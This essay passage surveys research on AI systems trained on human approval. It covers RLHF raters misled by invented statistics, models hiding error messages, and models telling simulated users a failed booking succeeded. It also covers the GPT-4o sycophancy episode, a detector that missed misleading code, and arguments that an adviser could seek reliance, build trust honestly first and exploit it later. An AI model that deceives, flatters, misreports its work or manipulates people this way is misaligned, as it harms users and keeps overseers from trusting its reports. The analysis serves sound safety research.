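Cursor reported the figures for Tab and Composer, and GitHub reported those for Copilot's newer model. Outside research gives some reason to doubt that acceptance rates reflect how useful suggestions are. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) measured how fast programmers worked with different language models and how often they accepted the models' suggestions.

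| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time spent coding, compared with CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | Less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | Less |

Programmers worked faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, but did not accept its suggestions more often. Acceptance did not differ significantly between the two (*p* = 0.19), so the result doesn't show that people preferred the less useful model. Acceptance did differ significantly between GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama (*p* < 0.001), although both saved time. Judging by their comments, participants felt that the larger CodeLlama's suggestions lacked context. A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance would probably have picked the one that people worked more slowly with.

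Acceptance rates also vary between programmers. Cursor describes an outside study of tens of thousands of its users, in which junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The same study found that companies merged 39% more *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes to a codebase, after Cursor made its agent the default. The increase is evidence of more output, but merging a pull request is itself a way of accepting a suggestion.

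An analysis of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of them. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) says the analysis left open whether quality holds up as a project takes in such code over months.

Evidence on how long agents' code lasts is less favourable. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026), a blog post about a study of 110,000 pull requests, reports that at every interval measured, programmers had changed or removed a larger share of code from OpenAI's Codex agent than of human code. After three days, about half of the lines people had added were unchanged, and the share for agents was well below that. But 75.3% of the Codex pull requests went to projects that no other user had starred, compared with 40.5% of the human ones. Many of these were probably personal or early-stage projects, where people often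 rewrite code regardless of who wrote it.

These studies compare different models, or agents with people, so they can't isolate the effect of training on acceptance. To isolate it, someone would have to compare the same model with and without this training and count the faults in its code over several months. Cursor already gives different versions to different users and tracks what happens to their edits, so it could run this test.

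## Language models trained on the approval of raters and users

Code assistants are rewarded according to what programmers do with their suggestions. Chatbot developers often ask people directly whether an answer is good, and train the model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward depends on a person's approval. The decider here is the person who judges the answer, either a paid rater during development or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, and approving the answer counts as accepting it.

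### From judgments to a reward

RLHF has three steps. People first judge a sample of the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. Developers usually assume that

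chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A's score is 1 higher than B's if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and 2 higher if they prefer A 88% of the time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly raises only the predicted approval. Correctness rises with it to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When raters rely on superficial signs such as quotations, as the trivia players did, training produces more of those signs instead.

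### When raters see only part of the work

A rater often cannot see everything a model did. She may read a summary of a web page that only the model opened, or a log that leaves out some of the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF in this situation. They assumed that the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and judges the work by its average value given that belief. Under this assumption, RLHF favours the work that looks best to her.

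For example, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows what to repair. Installing with error messages visible is therefore worth 2.5 on average, and installing with them suppressed is worth 2.

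A rater who finds no message in the log doesn't know whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried it. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values the empty log at −3, compared with −5 for a visible error. Suppressing the messages now seems worth 3.5 on average, so training favours it. This advantage would disappear only if she were at least 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

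Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the rater overestimates the work, and by more than she would have overestimated the best possible work. They also describe the opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which the model gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

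The same task can produce both faults. Suppose another program also installs successfully half the time, and prints nothing when it does. A quiet success is worth 6, a success with a long log that the user must read is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and skipping the installation is worth 0. The next table shows how the options look to a rater who believes an empty log has a 20% or 50% chance of meaning success.

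| What the assistant does | Real average value | Apparent value at 20% | Apparent value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Installs with a long log | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

An assistant trained on the approval of a suspicious rater learns to produce long logs, while one trained on the approval of a more trusting rater learns to skip the installation. Neither learns to do the installation without long logs, which would be the best behavior.

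Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best possible, at least one of the two faults must be present. The proof assumes that the same work always leaves the same visible record. It starts from the identity

apparent value = real value + overestimation − underestimation.

If the trained model's work looks better to the rater than the best possible work but is really worse, the rater must overestimate it more than the best possible work, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

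A rater who knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly, as the decider in the persuasion game does. Raters don't have that knowledge, but developers could correct for what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated rater in four versions of the two installation tasks. Standard RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, while the corrected method found it in three, once by luck. The correction requires an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, and it cannot recover what the rater never sees. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her feedback contains no information about how much worse she would consider the suppression.

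### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers knew the right answers to the questions and had an average of 34 tests to check each program.

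For the questions, they trained the model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs this way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests.

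Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The next table gives the results. Its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

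| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

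Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent, and the model supported them with invented statistics or passages picked selectively from the text. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters depended more on their own tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests and convinced her completely that it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

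The programming reward contributed to this directly, because it depended only on passing simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence about ordinary practice, because developers use such preferences to evaluate and train commercial models. But both models in the study were small ones from 2023, so its percentages don't describe current chatbots.

In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct. Their answers became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment. On the questions, training had not improved the arguments, so raters often said they were unsure. A company choosing between the two kinds of model by approval would probably pick the one trained on approval, although the other was right more often.

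The researchers also tried to use the model's internal activity to detect the misleading programs. Their detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### Users who reward bad advice

A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, which can therefore learn only what works on raters in general. A user may reveal a lot about herself before she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers tested what a model learns from such feedback. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played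 the users, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | No mention of an error | To say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking it | To leave out the risks |
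| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

The researchers then made most of the users in the first setting reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to do so, almost exclusively with those users. Two users could begin with almost identical conversations and get opposite advice because one user's description of herself suggested that she was easily convinced. The researchers found the same effect when the description did not mention gullibility.

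A model gets more approval by treating the groups differently, even if one of them is tiny. Suppose that 98 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but if it can tell the groups apart, it can get all 100. Training therefore rewards treating them differently as long as the model can find some clue to which group a user belongs to.

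Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler behaviour. In the booking task, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to discourage users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter didn't flag as harmful.

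Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A tester who presents the model with average users will rarely include the clues that trigger the behaviour.

The experiment shows that a model that almost always behaved well can learn, through an ordinary training method, to identify such users and exploit them. It cannot show how many real people would reward the same behaviour. The simulated user gave her rating before finding out that she had no ticket, but a real person who learns this at the airport might never use the product again. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setting for risky first steps is unrealistic. In most settings, the same small model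 played both the user and the assistant, so some of the learned tactics may work on that model but not on people. Testing this on real users would mean giving some of them harmful advice, which the researchers considered ethically difficult and expensive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, six months after that study, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to VentureBeat (2025), the chatbot began to praise virtually any idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

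OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

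OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it.

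Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user data. That data included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn these ratings by flattering users would therefore pass the A/B test because of its flattery.

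By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its release process, promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when its metrics look good, and planned an early trial for interested users. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help where users later regret advice they liked, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

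OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed. The system prompt may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. Fortune also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who noted that the company's own specification for its models has a section against such behaviour.

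### Flattery in later models and its effect on users

Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when disagreement would serve her better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful conduct.

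The researchers then measured how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to affirm them or not. The affirming model supported users about as often as leading commercial products do. People who talked to it felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to the other model. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts and 1,605 participants.

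People trusted the affirming model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and that it was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person significantly changed the effect on judgment. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show how many failed to apologize.

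Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default behaviour of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with its behaviour under three system prompts. One prompt told the model to put accuracy above agreement, one told it to be mildly sycophantic, and one told it to be strongly sycophantic. In the first test below, the model read the same conflict from each side. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

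| Version | Took both sides of the same conflict | Still correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Default | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% | 8.7% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54.4% on general-knowledge questions that did not include a user's opinion. The prompts had therefore changed how the model responded to people without changing its general knowledge. On questions with two options, the default version also matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, while a neutral model would match it half the time.

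Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version lower than the default for both trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). They also rated it the least respectful of the four. Training a model on these ratings would move it away from the objective version, which had best withstood pressure to give wrong answers.

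However, the two sycophantic versions did not earn significantly better ratings than the default. A developer seeking approval may therefore have little reason to make an already agreeable model more agreeable. The versions also did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinion or, in a separate study with 198 people, the quality of the emails they wrote with the model's help. People who talked to the objective version became less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default, but the statistical evidence for an overall effect on loss of confidence was borderline.

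These ratings may reflect the model's manner as well as disagreement, because the prompts also changed its warmth and tone. Manner and disagreement are difficult to separate in training too. An April 2026 paper in Nature, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), links them in its title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their participants never chose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one.

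### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Training on people's preferences does not seem to be the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The largest increase generally came before preference training, during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. On a test of whether models give up correct answers, preference training left SmolLM3's sycophancy unchanged and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 percentage points. The comparison with the earliest stage, before fine-tuning, is uncertain because some of the models' responses at that stage were malformed.

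*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found the opposite for OLMo-3-7B, where sycophancy emerged during preference training. The developers used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the better answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much. They conclude that the model learned the difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the answers, even though the better answers didn't openly show it. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. The two papers may disagree because they measure sycophancy differently.

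Both results are consistent with the 2024 experiments, which compared models before and after training on approval. The results suggest that a developer who stopped using approval as a reward would still have a sycophantic model if the example answers it was trained on, or the models that wrote them, were sycophantic.

### Training against sycophancy

Rewarding models for correctness can reduce the problem. In Wen and colleagues' comparison run, models trained this way misled raters far less often. This method requires known right answers, which developers have for programming problems but not for a quarrel between friends. Another approach is to change the training examples, as Wei and colleagues did when they reduced sycophancy with simple synthetic data.

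*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) changes the training method to find the model that behaves most like the one ordinary RLHF would produce, on the condition that agreement with users' opinions does not rise during training. In principle, this keeps the other improvements from people's feedback. The condition only prevents an increase, so it would not remove any sycophancy the model had already learned.

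*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can also make a model worse at changing its mind when it should. If users challenge every answer, a model that is right 80% of the time at first will stay at 80% if it never gives way. It can do better by changing its answer only when a user has a valid correction, but it then has to distinguish a good argument from mere insistence. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective version to hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. Their pressure test could not show whether it followed this instruction, because the simulated user argued for wrong answers and a model that ignored every objection would also have scored well.

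## Whether seeking to be relied on is a form of power-seeking

Developers usually reward approval or acceptance one answer or one conversation at a time. But a decider who relies on an adviser will accept more of its later advice, so an adviser with a stake in later decisions can gain from being relied on. *Reliance-seeking* is behaviour that raises a decider's future reliance on an adviser beyond what the quality of its advice warrants. Some AI safety researchers argue that capable systems will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and this argument can be adapted to advisers.

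### From accepted advice to power

The argument has four steps:

1. An adviser affects the world only through the advice that deciders accept.
2. The more a decider relies on it, the wider the range of outcomes it can bring about.
3. A wider range of outcomes helps with many different goals.
4. Reliance is therefore useful to advisers with many different goals, even if none of them values it for its own sake.

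Suppose a manager choosing between two suppliers would have a 50% chance of picking either on her own. If she follows an adviser in 20% of cases, the adviser can move the chance that she picks the first supplier anywhere between 40% and 60%. If she follows it in 90% of cases, the range is 5% to 95%. An adviser rewarded when she picks the first supplier and one rewarded when she picks the second would both gain from her following their advice more often. Philosophers call this kind of usefulness *instrumental value*. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals.

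The third step has an exception for an adviser scored on correct decisions, which gains from reliance only where its advice is better than the manager's own judgment. An adviser with an outside goal gains whether or not its advice is better.

In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, will by default have an "instrumental incentive to optimize the programmers/users" if its goal involves steps that interact with them. He adds that a system built to follow instructions will predict more success if its users give it easier ones. An adviser scored on correct decisions could likewise gain by steering people towards easy questions. Yudkowsky makes the claim in a single paragraph and says little about how strong the incentive is or when something else outweighs it.

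### What else an adviser would need

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that people often appeal to instrumental convergence too loosely, and says he did so himself in earlier work. An AI can have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He lists three kinds of prerequisite for dangerous power-seeking.

The *agency* prerequisites are that the system makes plans, acts on them, carries them through, and considers plans that involve gaining power. To meet them, an adviser would have to treat a person's trust as a step towards a later result and choose its answers accordingly. Copilot's 2022 filter could not do this, because it only added up 11 inputs. A chatbot could perhaps describe such a plan without using one to choose its answers, a distinction Carlsmith draws for language models in general. A chatbot without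 memory between conversations would also have trouble carrying a plan from one to the next.

The *motivation* prerequisites are that the system cares about outcomes, and does so far enough ahead to gain power and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, which leaves no time to hack into extra computers even if they would help. Similarly, an assistant that only has to book one ticket has no use for the customer's trust next month, but one that manages someone's retirement savings could have years to use it.

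The *incentive* prerequisites are met when seeking power is the better choice overall by the system's own standards. Carlsmith compares the best ordinary option with the best power-seeking one, which may succeed or fail. In his example, an employee who could steal $10 million from her company has to weigh the money against life on the run, her dislike of lying and stealing, the chance of getting caught, and how much she likes her job.

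The same comparison works for an adviser that earns commissions on a hospital's purchases. Suppose honest advice would earn it 30. It could instead exaggerate its record, win the hospital's reliance, and then recommend bad purchases too. That would earn 60 if it worked and 10 if the hospital noticed and stopped using it. If *p* is the chance of success, exaggerating is better when

60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 30,

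which means when *p* is above 40%. If the adviser's training also gave it an aversion to dishonesty worth 10, success would be worth only 50 and *p* would have to exceed 50%. If the hospital also imposed a penalty that reduced the value of failure to −20, *p* would have to exceed 71%. Carlsmith calls changes to what a system values *motivation control* and changes to its available options *option control*, and expects safety to depend on a mix of the two.

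He expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or come close, because useful assistants need to plan and pursue results. He is less sure about the incentives. He describes the traditional argument as assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. The risk of failure and the need for unpleasant methods would then hardly matter, so even a small instrumental value of power would be enough to motivate a takeover. An adviser that a person can ignore has far less power than that.

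Seeking reliance can take much less effort and risk than seeking other kinds of power. A confident tone or a compliment may be enough, so an AI adviser doesn't need to break into a computer system. If the attempt fails, the person may dismiss it as awkward style. The adviser also gains less power, because it can act only through that person's decisions.

### If training scores one exchange at a time

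A common reason to doubt that advisers will make short-term sacrifices to be relied on later is that their training doesn't reward it. If developers score each conversation separately, a model that gives up approval today to gain more next week receives less reward, so training makes that behaviour rarer.

How far this goes depends on which actions share a reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers models that seek reward on the current *episode*, which it defines as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode can span many conversations, because one reward can depend on work from all of them. If a company rewarded a model when a customer renewed her subscription, the whole month before the renewal could be one episode.

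In basic reinforcement learning, the reward that counts for an action is its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the next one, and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an answer lowers the model's reward by 1 now but, by increasing the user's reliance, raises it by 0.5 in each of the next three exchanges. If *γ* = 0, as when developers score each exchange alone, the answer's return is −1. If *γ* = 0.9, the return is about +0.22, so training favours the answer. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight could therefore reward the model for keeping users reliant.

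Developers can also select models outside the reward process by comparing versions and keeping the ones people use, so a version that happens to make users dependent may survive even if no single answer was rewarded for doing so. In an essay, Redwood Research describes a related possibility, an *influence-seeker*, which gives up current reward if that helps it stay in use. The essay suggests that developers who train away visible reward-seeking could end up with such a model. The argument is not backed by an experiment, and the essay calls it far from certain that models of this general kind will arise.

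Training on single exchanges doesn't reward a model for later influence, so the model is less likely to sacrifice reward now to gain it. But this training can still increase reliance as a side effect, because a confident tone that gets advice accepted today may also make the user more likely to follow the adviser tomorrow.

### If the decider can stop relying on it

Reliance seems to be a weak form of power because a person can stop following an adviser at any time. A system that controls its own computers doesn't depend on anyone's continued consent in this way.

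However, the person has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose she stops using the adviser the first time she discovers a misleading recommendation. If she discovers half of the misleading recommendations, she receives two on average before she stops. If she discovers one in 50, she receives 50. She is likely to notice bad advice about code when the program crashes, but unlikely to notice bad advice about her career, because many other things affect how it turns out.

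Users may also find it harder over time to stop relying on an adviser. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to assess equipment can't easily go back to its own judgment. An adviser that gained from continued use would have a reason to encourage such changes. Similarly, an assistant that had its own goal, unlike the one in the off-switch game, could have a reason to disable its switch.

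### Reliance that good advice earns

Good advice also makes people rely on an adviser, and they are usually right to do so, so a rising acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of reliance-seeking. Identifying reliance-seeking requires checking whether people follow the adviser more than its accuracy justifies, and whether the adviser did something to cause that.

Suppose a manager is right 70% of the time on her own. An adviser is right 90% of the time about contracts and 60% about staffing, and the two kinds of question are equally common. If the adviser states both rates, she should follow it on contracts and ignore it on staffing, which makes her right 80% of the time. If it states only its overall accuracy of 75%, she should follow it on everything, which makes her right 75% of the time. The overall figure is true, but giving it alone doubles how often she relies on the adviser and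 makes her decisions less accurate than if she knew both rates.

Other signs come from how the adviser treats alternatives to itself. An adviser that aims at good decisions will tell the manager when another source is better, and will teach her to answer a recurring question herself if that saves her time, even though both reduce its future use. A reliance-seeking adviser would leave out the other source, or give her answers in a form she can't learn from. An observer needs to know what the adviser could have said instead, because silence about other sources is harmless if none are better.

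An adviser can show any of these signs without having a plan. For example, a model can learn to state only its overall accuracy because users approved when it did so. Calling that power-seeking would stretch Carlsmith's use of the term, since the model isn't pursuing a later result. Reliance-seeking is power-seeking in his sense when the adviser increases reliance as part of a plan to use it. The distinction matters because an adviser with such a plan may behave well for a long time before acting on it.

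### When it pays to be honest first

Economists studied this kind of patience before chatbots existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only by giving accurate and valuable information, and becomes credible by doing so repeatedly. The theory explains how people can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, and when someone benefits from exploiting a good reputation.

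In an invented example, a person makes two decisions with advice from an adviser that may be honest or self-interested. Her trust is the probability she assigns to its being honest, and she follows its advice with that same probability. Trust starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after true advice, and falls to 0.1 after false advice. A self-interested adviser gains 2 if she follows false advice on the first decision, 10 if she follows it on the second, and nothing from giving true advice.

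| First advice | Expected gain now | Trust afterwards | Expected gain later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| False | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |

The self-interested adviser therefore does best by telling the truth first and misleading her later, when more is at stake. This holds even if she may not come back, as long as the probability *k* that she returns is above one in seven, because honesty first is worth 8*k* and lying first is worth 1 + *k*.

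Her trust may also be mistaken. By Bayes's rule, the trust levels in the example are correct if honest advisers are wrong about 9% of the time and only about 23% of self-interested ones begin with true advice. If every self-interested adviser did the calculation above, all would begin with true advice. She would then learn almost nothing about the adviser's motives from one accurate answer, and her trust should stay close to 0.5.

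Smaller stakes would help her find out. If the second decision were worth only 1 to the adviser, it would get 0.8 by being honest first and 1.1 by lying first, so it would lie at once and reveal itself while little was at stake. An adviser that expected much larger decisions after those two might still wait to lie.

The adviser's early honesty depends on feedback. If the decider never learns whether the first advice was true, her trust stays at 0.5. Being honest first is then worth 5 to the adviser and lying first is worth 6, so the adviser does better by misleading her both times. Feedback protects her on the first decision, but it also builds the trust that the adviser exploits on the second.

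An adviser's wish to persuade someone again can also benefit that person. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, point out that advertisers, credit rating agencies, politicians and many others depend on a record of honesty. Wanting to persuade people in the future can make such advisers credible now, provided that someone records whether they were honest. A reputation can therefore partly replace the commitment in the persuasion game. An adviser that always expects more business may never find it worthwhile to exploit its reputation by being dishonest.

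### A record of help and a wrong answer

Whether an AI adviser could benefit from such a strategy depends on how people respond to its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The first four discussions gave the adviser a record, and the fifth tested the effect of that record.

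In the third experiment, 203 US undergraduates talked to GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. For the fifth discussion, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The next table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

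| After each discussion, students | Model was right the first four times | Model was wrong the first four times |
|---|---|---|
| learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a record of good advice made the model far more persuasive when it was wrong, which is the effect that a strategy of being honest first requires. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions that students were unsure about, the model persuaded 90% of them when its previous advice had all been right and 89% when it had all been wrong.

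Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming an answer. Among students given feedback, the message persuaded 25% of those who had previously received right answers and 6% of those who had received wrong ones. On the main measure, the effect of past accuracy was not significantly smaller for these messages than for conversations. Students may therefore have simply learned that the source was usually right, without forming a bond with the model.

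The experiments give less support to the idea that advisers have to build trust slowly. In the fourth experiment, 140 people recruited online discussed questions with GPT-5. It persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with in the first discussion and 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 83% came mostly from discussions in which the model was right. A fairer comparison, which was not planned in advance, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the evidence for it was also weak. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

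For a self-interested adviser, that would make hiding mistakes more valuable than building a track record. It would also mean that the right to stop relying on an adviser protects people less, because they often fail to use it. In the first experiment, students learned that the model had been wrong four times in a row, but it still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had instructed the model to mislead the students, who were about as likely to suspect this as to think it had made honest errors.

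These discussions lasted a few minutes each, all in one session, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. People who use a chatbot for months on matters they care about may become more cautious or more dependent. The model also followed the researchers' instructions, so the results measure how useful a record of help could be to it, not whether it would try to build one on its own.

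### Persuasion, trust and money

The strongest evidence that conversations with AI can change what people do comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI systems tried to change people's views on British policy and moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000.

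Much of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

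In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

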